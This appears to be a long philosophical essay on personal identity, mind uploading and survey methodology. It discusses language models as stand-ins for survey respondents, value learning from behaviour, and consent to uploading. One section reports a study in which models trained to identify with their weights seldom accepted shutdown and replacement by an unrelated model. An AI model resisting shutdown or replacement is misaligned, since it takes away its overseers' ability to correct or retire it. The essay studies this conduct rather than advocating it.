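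Newer models also vary less than people do. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and compared their scores with those of 5,171 adults. The models gave their own answers rather than playing a role. Their scores were closer together than people's, and each model's score changed little over ten repetitions. Asking one model repeatedly, or several models once, is therefore an unreliable way to estimate how much people disagree.

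When a question has a set of distinct answers, researchers can measure how much a model's distribution of answers differs from the human one. They take the difference between the two shares for each answer, ignoring its sign, then add up the differences and halve the total. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. It equals the share of the model's responses that would have to change to match the human distribution.

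Suppose a model always answers "death" to the teletransporter question, which philosophers answered 35.2% "survival", 40.1% "death" and 24.8% "other". The distance is

½ × (|0 − 0.352| + |1 − 0.401| + |0 − 0.248|) ≈ 0.60.

The model chose the most common answer, yet 60% of its responses would have to change. A model that picked among the three answers at random would do much better here. On the experience machine, where 76.9% of philosophers declined, 13.3% accepted and the remaining 9.8% gave some other answer, it would do worse:

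| Model's behaviour | Distance, teletransporter | Distance, experience machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common answer | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Picks one of three answers at random | 0.09 | 0.44 |

A constant answer fits worst where people are most divided, which is where representing the division matters most. But a short distance doesn't show that a model represents the division. The random picker, at a distance of 0.09, matches the teletransporter totals fairly well without any information about who gives which answer. Philosophers who think people survive the teletransporter are also much more likely to think they survive uploading (a correlation of 0.65), whereas random answers to the two questions would be uncorrelated. To test a model properly, researchers would have to compare correlations between answers as well as the totals.

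### What the model has already read

A model may predict a survey's results accurately because they were in its training data. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera rule this out for their benchmark because OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo before the survey of physicists and philosophers was published. That argument would not work for a 2026 model tested on the 2020 PhilPapers survey, because those results have been online for years.

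Philosophical writing in a model's training data can skew its answers, as published results can. Even GPT-3.5-turbo could have been trained on many older books and articles about scientific realism. Teletransportation, fission and the experience machine are also standard examples in philosophy, so the training data presumably contains many discussions of them by philosophers and far fewer answers from people who had never considered the cases. A model trained on this data might give a philosophy lecturer's answer when asked to predict the public's.

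Opinion polls give some reason to expect that language models predict people's answers less accurately when the questions are unfamiliar. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a test in which the company wrote short profiles of 1,500 real respondents, based on demographic traits and party identity, and asked GPT-4o-mini to predict each person's answers. It says that models can draw on thousands of published polls about Donald Trump, but calls the models "severely lacking" on novel questions. Verasight is a polling company, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it was new.

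The best test would use new vignettes and collect the model's predictions before anyone published the human answers. It should include cases where the standard theories of identity disagree with ordinary opinion. In the experiments by Latham and colleagues, for example, most participants judged that they would survive a procedure that preserved neither their mind nor their body. A model that applied the standard theories would predict the opposite.

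### Wording, order and refusals

People's answers change with the wording, so a model that predicts people well should predict those changes too. When De Freitas and Rips described what it feels like to wake up as a copy, the share of participants whose answer excluded the copy fell by 39 percentage points. A model that forecast this drop would have learned something about human judgment. If the model's own answer changed with the description, that would show only that its answer is unstable, perhaps for reasons unrelated to why people's answers change.

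Even a short instruction can change a model's answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked the eight models 42 questions about human nature, knowledge and reality. Telling the models in one sentence that they were philosophers moved their answers toward the view that reality is spiritual. A 171-word passage on mindfulness and compassion shifted their answers on more than half of the positions in the survey. The same instructions had smaller effects on the questionnaire about whether the world is good and safe, so stability on one set of questions doesn't guarantee stability on another. None of the questions concerned identity cases.

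Models may also favour an option because of its place in the list. Researchers usually put "survives" first in half the trials and "dies" first in the other half, so that any preference for the first option cancels out. But averaging the two halves can hide that preference. A model that always picks the first option would choose "survives" in 50% of trials, the same as a model that ignored the order and was evenly divided. Reporting the halves separately would distinguish them, because the model that always picks the first option would choose "survives" in 100% of trials in one half and 0% in the other, while the evenly divided model would stay at 50% in both.

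Refusals cause another difficulty, since developers often train models not to take sides. Santurkar (2023) observes that subjective questions have no correct response and that even a refusal encodes an opinion. Suppose that in 64 trials a model answers "survives" 24 times, "dies" 8 times and declines 32 times. "Survives" makes up 75% of its responses if the researcher drops the refusals and 37.5% if she keeps them. Counting the refusals as "other" would also be misleading. A philosopher who chooses "other" may have concluded that the question has no answer, whereas a model may decline because of its training.

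Adding "if you had opinions" to the prompt may avoid a refusal, but it doesn't remove the other effects of post-training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from before and after post-training. The earlier version's ratings of how good, safe and alive the world is were within the human range, while the later version's were all below it. If the same thing happens with questions about survival, an assistant's verdict could be further from human opinion than the text it learned from. But the comparison involved only one model, and a model could still predict people's answers accurately even if its own verdicts moved away from human opinion.

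These problems affect anyone who wants to use models in place of survey participants. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that this substitution could cut opinion research off from the people it is supposed to describe. Researchers could still use models to find ambiguous wording before a study, because the data would come from real participants.

### What models say about their own copies

Duplication is routine for language models, since the same model can run on thousands of computers at once and a developer can copy or delete it. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether training a model to use "I" in a particular way affects its answers about duplication and deletion.

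Hao and Ho trained five openly available models on five self-descriptions, using 1,200 short dialogues for each. Depending on the self-description, "I" referred to the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training), its family of related models, its goal, its preferences, or the single process now running. The dialogues covered what the model was and when it would end, but included no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then told each model that an identical copy was running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was the model itself. In a separate scenario, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work either to an identical copy or to an unrelated model.

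| "I" refers to | Says the copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified (before this training) | Under 1% | 47% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% |
| Family | 39% | 74% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% |

Models trained to identify with the running process never answered that the copy was them. Those trained to identify with their weights accepted an unrelated replacement only 18% of the time, so they had not simply become more willing to shut down. The 39% for family partly reflects how Hao and Ho counted the answers. Many of the models' negative answers described both copies as parts of one self, which resembles the view of participants who said that Derek was at both houses.

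The models were asked about software, not human beings, so the figure of under 1% is not evidence that people reject identity with their copies. The answers also depended heavily on which self-description the researchers gave the models. A developer could train a model to call every copy "me" without teaching it anything new about people, and in principle the model could predict human answers to the teletransporter question equally well before and after that training.

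The training might still affect how a model answers questions about humans. A model that has learned to identify with its preferences might become more likely to say that a person survives uploading, since an emulation would have the same preferences. Researchers could check by asking the model to judge human cases and predict survey results before and after the training. If only its judgments changed, the model would have kept what it had learned about people but would give users different advice about whether to upload themselves.

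## Whether there is a settled judgment to learn

A language model could learn to predict how people answer a question about uploading even if none of them had a view before someone asked. Some philosophers doubt that the question has an answer, because the concept of a person developed in a world without replicas or divided brains.

### The argument from past use

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine objected to asking what sameness of person logically requires in unprecedented circumstances. He thought the question assumed that words have a force "beyond what our past needs have invested them with". His objection can be set out as an argument:

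1. People's past uses of a concept, and the needs those uses served, determine what it applies to.
2. In ordinary life, the same body, the same mental history and a single successor go together.
3. Teletransportation, uploading and fission separate them.
4. Past use therefore doesn't determine whether "same person" applies in these cases.

The table shows four rules that a child could learn from everyday examples. All four give the same answer for a friend who comes back from lunch and for a stranger, so those examples can't show which rule the child has learned.

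| Rule | Friend after lunch | Stranger | Total amnesia | Teletransportation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same body | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| Same mind | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| Both | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Either | Same | Different | Same | Same |

In *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, Wagner (2022) defends a version of this argument. He argues that the concept of a person would have developed differently if people sometimes split into two equally good successors. He accepts imaginary cases that respect the facts about real people, such as an old general who has forgotten his boyhood. But he rejects using intuitions about teletransportation or fission to draw conclusions about real patients, such as whether someone with advanced Alzheimer's is still the person who signed an advance directive. This restriction may improve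 medical ethics, but it wouldn't help someone deciding whether to upload herself.

The second premise isn't quite true. Amnesia and dementia separate a mental history from a body. People have also told stories about spirits, reincarnation and exchanged bodies for thousands of years, and listeners follow them easily. If these uses of the concept help determine what it applies to, it may already cover some of the philosophers' cases.

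Past use of a concept can also extend to new cases if people have a theory about what they are classifying. Someone who has seen only white swans can recognise a black one if she thinks ancestry makes a bird a swan. Similarly, someone who believes that people are souls, and that the soul goes wherever the mind goes, can judge that a traveller survives teletransportation. Her judgment may be determinate even if there are no souls. So individuals may have settled judgments for a learner to recover even where the public concept has a gap.

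Latham and colleagues suggest in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* that having a concept involves fairly stable dispositions to apply it to imaginary as well as actual cases. Most of their participants judged that they survived in every version of the story, so people seem to extend the concept similarly. But the researchers didn't retest anyone, so their results don't show how stable those dispositions are.

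### Thought experiments as experiments

Critics also compare imaginary cases with physical experiments, which should exclude outside influences on the result (objectivity), give the same result when repeated (reliability) and measure what the experimenter meant to measure (validity).

Teletransportation is hard to judge objectively because it would change much more than travel. If the machine could store a scan, a traveller could arrive a century after leaving, and a mother could step out younger than her daughter. People in such a world might think about death differently, and readers have to decide how much of this to imagine. Kathleen Wilkes, who also doubted the evidence from brain division, worried that these unstated background assumptions could influence their conclusions.

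The worry is most serious for a philosopher who relies on her own reaction, because she may not notice which assumption produced it. Survey researchers can state an assumption in one version of a vignette and omit it from another, as Latham and colleagues did with the stream of consciousness. Researchers can't test every assumption this way, but they can test the ones most likely to matter.

The critics also take disagreement between people as a sign that thought experiments are unreliable. That is fair if the experiment is meant to discover whether the traveller really survives, since people who disagree can't all be right. But if it is meant to discover what each person thinks, different answers are no more a fault than different thermometer readings in two rooms. Its reliability then depends on whether the same person gives the same answer again.

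An intuition's validity also depends on what it is used to show. A reaction to teletransportation may be good evidence of what someone would say if a company offered to teletransport her, even if it is poor evidence about how real people persist.

### What the evidence of stability covers

Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, argues that philosophical intuitions vary much less than he expected. In one large study, participants read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and 47% said that people there could have free will. The split was similar across world regions, with no significant differences. Another team tested 14 cases in which philosophers had suspected that men's and women's intuitions would differ, and found a difference in only one.

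Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich count 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report demographic differences in philosophical intuitions (quoted in a blog post by Downes). Knobe replies in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that even these studies show surprising similarity between groups, since a difference can be statistically significant and still small.

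Even if Knobe is right, a stable percentage doesn't show that individuals have stable judgments. The 47% could be the same people each time, or individuals might change their answers from one day to the next while the percentage stays the same.

Knobe also counts framing effects as inconsistency rather than instability, because the participants read different questions. His evidence therefore leaves open whether people would answer differently if the questions were reworded. On The Experimental Philosophy Blog, he gives an example of intuitions that are stable but inconsistent. He thinks that a careless person who causes no harm deserves little blame, that one who behaves identically but causes harm deserves a lot, and that the outcome alone can't make a difference to blame. He has all three intuitions in every situation, but they can't all be right.

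Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, discusses the effects of rewording questions and changing their order. She argues that framing effects don't by themselves make moral intuitions unreliable, because reliability also depends on how many judgments they change. In one of her examples, Nick lies about a defect in the car he is selling to Kathy. When participants first read that Kathy was a stranger and later that she was a friend, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that a participant's judgment had a 22% chance of depending on the order.

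But 22% is only the minimum, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The share could be as high as 46% if each participant has a fixed answer for each order. Andow says in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing may also affect how strong an intuition is without changing its content. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that framing effects would be a problem even if they changed only a minority of judgments.

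Identity judgments may also be more sensitive to framing than judgments about used cars. When De Freitas and Rips described what waking up as a copy feels like, they changed the answers of at least 39% of people.

A replication project led by Florian Cova repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, and about 70% of the results held up. This is good evidence that the field's findings are more than chance, but it isn't evidence that the participants have settled judgments, because framing effects can replicate too.

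### Preferences that people construct

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it instead of retrieving one they already had. He and Sarah Lichtenstein found evidence for this in how people evaluate bets. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 15% chance of $60, so that each is worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one. Setting a price seems to make them think about the size of the prize, while choosing seems to make them think about the chance of winning, so there may be no single ranking behind the two answers.

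Irrelevant numbers can influence the result too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

Questions about survival may work similarly. "Do you survive?" may lead someone to look for a rule about persons, while "How much would you pay to spare the replica an hour of pain?" may lead her to picture someone suffering. Her answers may seem to conflict without either one necessarily misreporting a judgment she already had.

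A constructed answer can still be determinate. Few people know offhand what 17 × 24 is, but anyone who works it out correctly, by any method, gets 408. A learner mainly needs to know whether different ways of thinking about a case lead someone to the same answer, even if she had none at the start.

### Whether reflection would settle the question

Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Someone who thinks that Lena is Anna, that Rita is Anna and that Lena isn't Rita would have to give up at least one of these beliefs, but consistency alone wouldn't determine which. Armstrong and Mindermann describe proposals of this kind as underdefined and disputed.

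Reflection does change people's minds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Amos Tversky in which researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants gave up their previous view. Those participants may have come to understand the puzzle better or simply yielded to the argument they had just heard.

Philosophers have thought about identity for much longer than survey participants, but they were still divided over the teletransporter in 2020. Reflection may have settled each philosopher's own view without leading them to agree.

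Researchers could test whether reflection uncovers a judgment or creates one. They could give 1,000 people the same arguments for and against survival by uploading, with half reading the arguments for it first and half reading the arguments against it first, and ask for their final views a month later. If belief in survival were clearly more common in one group, the order would have shaped some people's views, even if everyone felt certain and never changed their minds again.

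In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a powerful AI system should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, so far as their wants agree. The proposal does not treat today's survey answers as final, and it seems to offer a way to handle confused intuitions about uploading, since the system would look for what people would think if they were no longer confused.

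The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that the many ways of idealising someone may give different results. Suppose Maya has to decide whether to enter the experience machine. One idealised Maya studies the arguments for ten years and decides to stay in reality. Another spends a year in the machine and a year outside it, and decides to go back in. The second has experience that the first lacks, but her year in the machine may also have changed what she cares about. The actual Maya could choose between these procedures, but she would be relying on the judgment that idealisation was meant to improve. An idealised Maya could choose only if someone had already decided how to idealise her.

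The objection matters less when the procedures agree. Nearly everyone in Rowland's experiment preferred a real life to an equally pleasant illusion, and most of them would plausibly still prefer it after any reasonable kind of reflection, though this is untested. When the procedures disagree, "what Maya would want on reflection" has no single answer, even though each procedure has a definite outcome.

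### Separating preferences from biases

A system can also infer what people want from what they do, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone is never enough to determine what a person wants. They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe directly. Her reward function R gives the value she places on each action in each situation. Her planner p turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, so a proposed planner and reward function fit her if p(R) = π.

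Even if the learner knows a person's policy π completely, any reward function R still fits, because some planner ignores R and produces π anyway. Watching her for longer can't help, since the learner can already predict everything she does.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an account, and find that some absurd accounts are among the simplest:

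| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows π whatever her values are |
| Doing exactly what she does | Always takes the most valued action |
| Not doing what she does | Always takes the least valued action |

Each of these needs little more than a description of π. Every sensible account also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. Let −p be the planner that does with any values what p would do with the opposite values, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Suppose Maya is good at getting what she wants. An account on which she wants the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it also fits her behaviour perfectly, and it is about as simple as the true one.

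These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any account short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any account people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

### What more observations would show

Suppose Maya refuses to enter the experience machine. Perhaps she values reality and chooses well, or perhaps she values only experience and favours the status quo. Other choices would separate these two accounts:

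| Choice | Values reality, chooses well | Values experience, favours the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in reality; machine slightly more pleasant | Reality | Reality |
| Starts in the machine; machine slightly more pleasant | Reality | Machine |
| Starts in neither; both equally pleasant | Reality | No preference |
| Starts in neither; machine slightly more pleasant | Reality | Machine |

Maya may also value reality and favour the status quo. Let r be the value she places on reality, s the value she places on keeping whatever life she already has, and e the machine's extra pleasure, all in the same units. Starting in reality, she enters the machine if e is greater than r + s. Starting in the machine, she leaves if e is less than r − s. If a researcher varies e and finds that her choice changes at 16 when she starts in reality and at 4 when she starts in the machine, then r + s = 16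 and r − s = 4, so r = 10 and s = 6.

The calculation assumes that the status quo adds a fixed amount. If Maya instead multiplies every loss by some number k, as in loss aversion, she enters when e is greater than kr and leaves when e is less than r/k. The same two results then imply that r = 8 and k = 2. A third experiment in which she starts in neither life could distinguish these models, because her choice should change at e = 10 under the first model and e = 8 under the second.

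But no further choice can show whether the 6 units in the first model are a bias. They may measure an irrational dislike of change or Maya's love for the life she has. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, but they differ on what a system meant to help her should do. If e is 12, the system should encourage her to leave reality for the machine if the units measure a dislike of change, but to stay where she is if they measure love for her life. Her choices also can't rule out the mirror-image Maya, who hates reality and always chooses what she wants least.

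To exclude such accounts, the learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as choosing well, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One such assumption might be that people usually choose what they value more, which excludes the mirror image. Another might be that a pull is a bias if the person would disown it after learning about it.

Given the second assumption, the learner might ask Maya. But her reply is more behaviour to interpret, and to rely on it the learner has to assume that she understands herself. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people often fail to see their own biases and that the order of questions can change how they assess their own values. Americans and Indians also explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Still, people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so Armstrong and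 Mindermann infer that people share some normative assumptions. A learner could start with those assumptions.

### Learning the spread of answers

Armstrong and Mindermann describe one later approach as a promising first try. The system starts by assuming that people choose roughly rationally, with random errors, and then adjusts its model of their planning to fit their systematic mistakes. The starting assumption steers the system away from the mirror-image Maya, but the system did not learn that assumption from her choices.

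Other researchers have tried to preserve disagreement. Many systems that learn from human preferences give each possible answer one score, so an even split between two groups with strong views can look the same as general indifference. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead. A wide distribution would indicate that the result depends on something missing from the data, such as who was answering or what they had in mind.

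A wide distribution doesn't show why people's answers differ, but repeated questions can narrow down the explanations. Suppose person i answers "survives" with probability pᵢ, and the average of these probabilities is p̄. The total variance of the answers then has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ between people + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

If answers are coded 0 and 1 and split evenly, their total variance is 0.25. All of it comes from differences between people if each person always gives the same answer, and from variation within each person if everyone answers by tossing a coin. If each person's answers on different occasions are independent, the within-person variance is half the share of people who change their answer on a retest. If 18% change, it is 0.09, which leaves 0.16 for differences between people. If researchers choose an equivalent wording at random each time, the within-person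 variance will include the effects of wording.

A learner that estimated both parts could distinguish a population that disagrees from one that has no settled answers. It still couldn't tell a consistent value from a consistent bias, because someone who always favours the status quo would look like someone firmly committed to one side.

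## Leaving the choice to each person

If nobody can establish whether people survive uploading, the obvious policy is to let each person decide. The metaphysical argument for this policy is that a person's own attitudes help determine what she survives, so she is the right person to ask. The political argument is that even though she may be wrong, nobody should force an answer on her that they can't show to be correct.

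### Whether attitudes can settle survival

The metaphysical argument depends on conventionalism, which *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* defines as the view that personal identity depends in some sense on people's beliefs, desires, social practices or language. Longenecker, in *Community-Made Selves*, illustrates its appeal with two communities. One fears the teletransporter as it fears death, and doesn't expect the replica to keep the traveller's promises. The other treats the machine as fast travel and expects the replica to keep them. Both communities seem justified, and conventionalists can explain this by saying that people in the second survive the machine and people in the first don't.

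Kovacs's *Diachronic Self-making* explains how a belief could make that difference. Like Lewis, Kovacs thinks long-lasting objects can share stages. Of the objects that share the traveller's stage today, one ends in the scanner and another continues on Mars. Her word "I" refers to whichever best fits her beliefs about herself, so she will travel if she expects to travel and die if she expects to die. Kovacs compares "I" with "now". On a day of showers, someone can truthfully say "It's raining now" during a two-second break in the rain, because she can use "now" to mean the whole day.

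Some beliefs can't settle what a person is or whether he survives, because they rest on misleading evidence. In *Self-made People*, Kovacs argues that people who believe a healthy leg isn't part of them are right, because their "I" refers to the rest of the body without the leg. This removes one objection to amputating it, that the request rests on an irrational mistake. But someone who merely hallucinates that he has lost an arm is wrong, because his evidence is misleading. By the same rule, a company that lied about the quality of its scans couldn't make its customers survive by convincing them that they would.

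Merricks (2001), in *Realism About Personal Identity Over Time*, had already objected to theories of this type. The traveller's attitudes only determine which object she refers to, so persuading herself that she will survive does not save the object that ends in the scanner. Kovacs agrees that the objects exist independently of her beliefs, and concedes that his view will probably require changing ordinary ideas about prudential concern.

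Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, make a stronger claim that avoids this objection. They compare persons with nations, which would be only territories and their inhabitants without certain practices. Similarly, they think a person is a conscious being together with practices such as planning for her future and anticipating what will happen to her. People take these practices for granted in ordinary life, but when body and mind are separated, the practices don't settle what happens to the person until people adopt a new one.

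Merricks had already argued against this stronger claim too. He held that wherever there is a fully developed, conscious human organism, someone like you or me exists, whatever conventions anyone has. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, who wrote their paper partly to answer him, argue that a human being with no plans and no concern for any future would be conscious but would not be a person. That is plausible as an account of the word "person", but less so as an account of survival. Someone so depressed that she has stopped caring about tomorrow can still be the one who has a toothache tomorrow.

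Even if conventionalism is true, the attitudes that determine whether someone survives may not be that person's own. In another of Longenecker's stories, Orin believes that teletransportation kills, but he lives among people who regard it as transport. One day he falls unconscious, and rescuers teletransport him to hospital, as is customary there. The man who wakes up thinks Orin is dead, calls himself Jurgen and says he is less than a year old. His friend Seika uses "you" to mean someone who went to school. Longenecker thinks that neither has sole authority over what "I" and "you" refer to in their conversations, so they have to negotiate, as a Briton and an American might over whether "tea" means a drink or a meal.

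Longenecker also suggests that when someone asks "Will I survive?" out of concern for herself, "I" may refer to the thinker regardless of her attitudes. If so, her attitudes would not settle the question when she has to choose.

### Choosing without proof

The political argument doesn't require conventionalism. It is strongest if there is a correct answer that nobody can check, which is Gäb's view in *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023). He thinks that after an upload he will either go on having experiences or not, but that no outside observer could tell which. He imagines a device that makes your brain mirror his. You would see the flower he sees and feel exactly as he does, but the two of you would still have separate experiences. So the content of an experience doesn't explain whose it is, and nobody has a theory that does.

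If intuitions can't settle whether a person survives uploading, a government that bans it may leave people to die who could have survived, and one that requires it for a pension may kill people. The person who would bear the loss has the best claim to decide which risk to take. Hospitals already do something similar when they let a competent adult refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, without endorsing the religion.

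But regulators normally treat doubt about whether a procedure works as a reason to keep it off the market, especially if failure is fatal. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, notes that some kinds of upload would amount to suicide if they failed to preserve identity. A defender of free choice can reply that trials can resolve doubts about a drug but not about identity, so waiting for proof would mean a permanent ban. This reply is good, but it covers only the philosophical question. Inspectors can check whether a scan recorded every connection in the brain and whether the emulation remembers its childhood, so customers shouldn't have to take those things on trust.

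### How wording can reverse the choice

Suppose an upload offers 100 good years to anyone who survives it. Leila is healthy and expects to live another 40 years without it, while Oscar is dying and expects to live one. If p is the probability of surviving the upload, it offers 100p expected years. On that measure, Leila should upload if p is above 0.4, and Oscar should if p is above 0.01.

| Person | Years without uploading | Should upload if p is above | At p = 0.3 (30 expected years) | At p = 0.5 (50 expected years) |
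|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 40 | 0.40 | Stays | Uploads |
| Oscar | 1 | 0.01 | Uploads | Uploads |

Suppose Leila puts p at 0.3 when one clinic's consent form reads "we will destroy your brain and start a copy", and at 0.5 when another clinic's form reads "your mind will move to a computer". The procedure is the same, but she would refuse at the first clinic and sign at the second. Both decisions would look like her own, but a system that deferred to her would in effect let whoever wrote the form decide.

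Oscar should upload whichever wording is used. If the forms can move p only between 0.3 and 0.5, they can reverse the choice only for people with 30 to 50 years left. The size of the shift is invented, since none of the surveys described earlier asked for a probability. But De Freitas and Rips changed many people's answers about a copy just by describing what it would feel like to wake up as one.

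On Kovacs's theory, the wording might even affect whether Leila survives. He suggests that when people are unsure, a belief could count once their confidence in it passes some threshold. If a form moved Leila past that threshold, it would have helped make its own prediction true. One form probably couldn't do this alone, because on this theory her survival depends on all her beliefs about herself, and the central ones matter more.

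Expected years are also a crude measure. Leila could reasonably prefer 40 nearly certain years to an even chance of 100. If there is no fact about whether she would survive, p isn't the probability of anything, and she would do better to ask how much she cares about the emulation.

Gäb thinks that a dying person should probably upload, because she has nothing to lose. But she does have something to lose if the emulation might suffer, which was the greatest worry of participants in the "Afterlives" study. If q is the probability that the 100 years would be as bad as good years are good, the upload is worth 100p(1 − 2q) good years. At p = 0.3, Oscar should refuse if q is above about 48%.

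### When consent is missing or someone else influences it

Suppose Leila has a non-destructive copy made to do her accounts. The emulation remembers agreeing to this, but Leila agreed expecting somebody else to do the work. If the emulation is a different person, she had no authority to consent for it. Nobody can ask a copy before it exists, so requiring its prior consent would rule out copying. A more workable rule would let the emulation refuse the work and decide whether to keep running.

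Deferring to everyone fails when successors disagree. Kovacs describes a medical student who divides in two. One successor qualifies as a doctor, and the other drops out and becomes an unsuccessful artist. Kovacs thinks the student becomes the doctor, because the doctor's life fits the student's expectations better. But the doctor may later believe she began to exist at the division, while the artist believes her plans to practise medicine have failed. On his theory, both are right, because "I" refers to a different object for each of them. If the student had a loan, a bank that deferred to both successors would have to collect all of it from the artist. Somebody else has to make a rule about such debts, preferably before the division.

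Young children don't yet have the beliefs that the metaphysical argument relies on. Kovacs suggests that public usage may determine what "this toddler" refers to, which would shift authority from the child to the community. On the political argument, parents would be risking someone else's life. A healthy ten-year-old with 75 years ahead of her should upload only if p is above 0.75, and she can decide for herself as an adult. A dying child can't wait, so her parents have to act on their own answer, whether they agree to the upload or refuse it.

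Adults who can't consent may have left evidence of their views. If Orin's rescuers knew what he thought about teletransportation, they had a strong reason to find an ambulance. Otherwise, they had to follow some default.

Defaults also influence people who are able to choose. Suppose that 1,000 dying patients are free to choose whether to upload, and that 300 firmly want to, 300 firmly don't, and 400 go along with whatever the hospital normally does. Then 700 will upload if uploading is the default and 300 if it isn't. The hospital could make everyone answer, but the answers of the 400 might then depend on how the question is worded.

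Economic pressure can change people's decisions without changing their views about survival. If employers come to prefer emulations, Leila's 40 remaining years may be worth only 25 good ones to her. The upload then becomes the better choice at p = 0.3, although she still thinks it will probably kill her. Social pressure can have the same effect. In Weijers's survey, people were more willing to accept a place in an experience machine when all their friends and family had already done so.

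Conventionalists have particular trouble explaining what is wrong with such pressure. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that a society could stop brown-haired people from being persons by destroying their concern for their own futures, though this would be slow and take massive intervention. By the same reasoning, a society that taught everyone to look forward to life as an emulation might make uploading survivable. Critics could then still object to the society's methods, but they could not object that the people who uploaded had died.

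Uploads themselves may be the most persuasive influence. As Gäb points out, an emulation will say that it is the original person whether or not it is. Suppose that it would say so 99% of the time in either case. Someone who began with p = 0.3 should then arrive at

(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.3.

Cheerful reports from a thousand emulations would not change p, though they might well persuade the emulations' relatives to upload too. These reports are better evidence about other things, such as whether life in a computer is pleasant.

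### Safeguards on the choice

Delay helps healthy people most. Leila could live another 39 years and upload in what would have been her last year, so she doesn't have to choose between uploading today and never uploading.

| Leila's plan | Expected years at p = 0.3 | Expected years at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Upload now | 30 | 50 |
| Never upload | 40 | 40 |
| Wait 39 years, then upload | 69 | 89 |

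Waiting is the best plan at either probability, so what she should do today no longer depends on the wording. She might lose the chance by dying suddenly or developing dementia, but even with a 50% risk of that after 39 years, waiting would still give her 64 expected years at p = 0.5. But for Oscar, a compulsory delay of six months could use up much of the time he has left, and he might die before it ended.

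A clinic could also ask each person in several wordings on different days, and go ahead only if she chose to upload every time. This would identify people like Leila, whose decision depends on how the form is worded. But the rule favours the status quo by treating staying biological as the safe answer. That does Leila little harm, because she can come back later, but a dying patient who wavers could lose her only chance to upload. Someone independent would also have to write the questions, since a clinic could easily produce four forms that all favour the same answer.

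Being able to reverse an upload would be valuable if it were possible. But once technicians have destroyed a brain, building a new one from the scan only produces another copy, which raises the same doubt about survival. They could leave the original unharmed during a trial period, but then going back would mean shutting down an emulation that might be a person and might not want to be shut down. The trial would show what an emulation's life is like, but it wouldn't settle whether that life would be Leila's.

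To limit economic pressure, a government could guarantee jobs, pensions and medical care to people who don't upload. This would keep Leila's 40 years from losing their value, but it wouldn't help if she wanted to upload only because her family had. The guarantee would also cost more per person covered as more people uploaded. If a hospital's running costs stayed the same while its patients fell from 5,000 to 500, the cost per patient would rise tenfold, and emulations might have to help pay for a hospital they have no use for.
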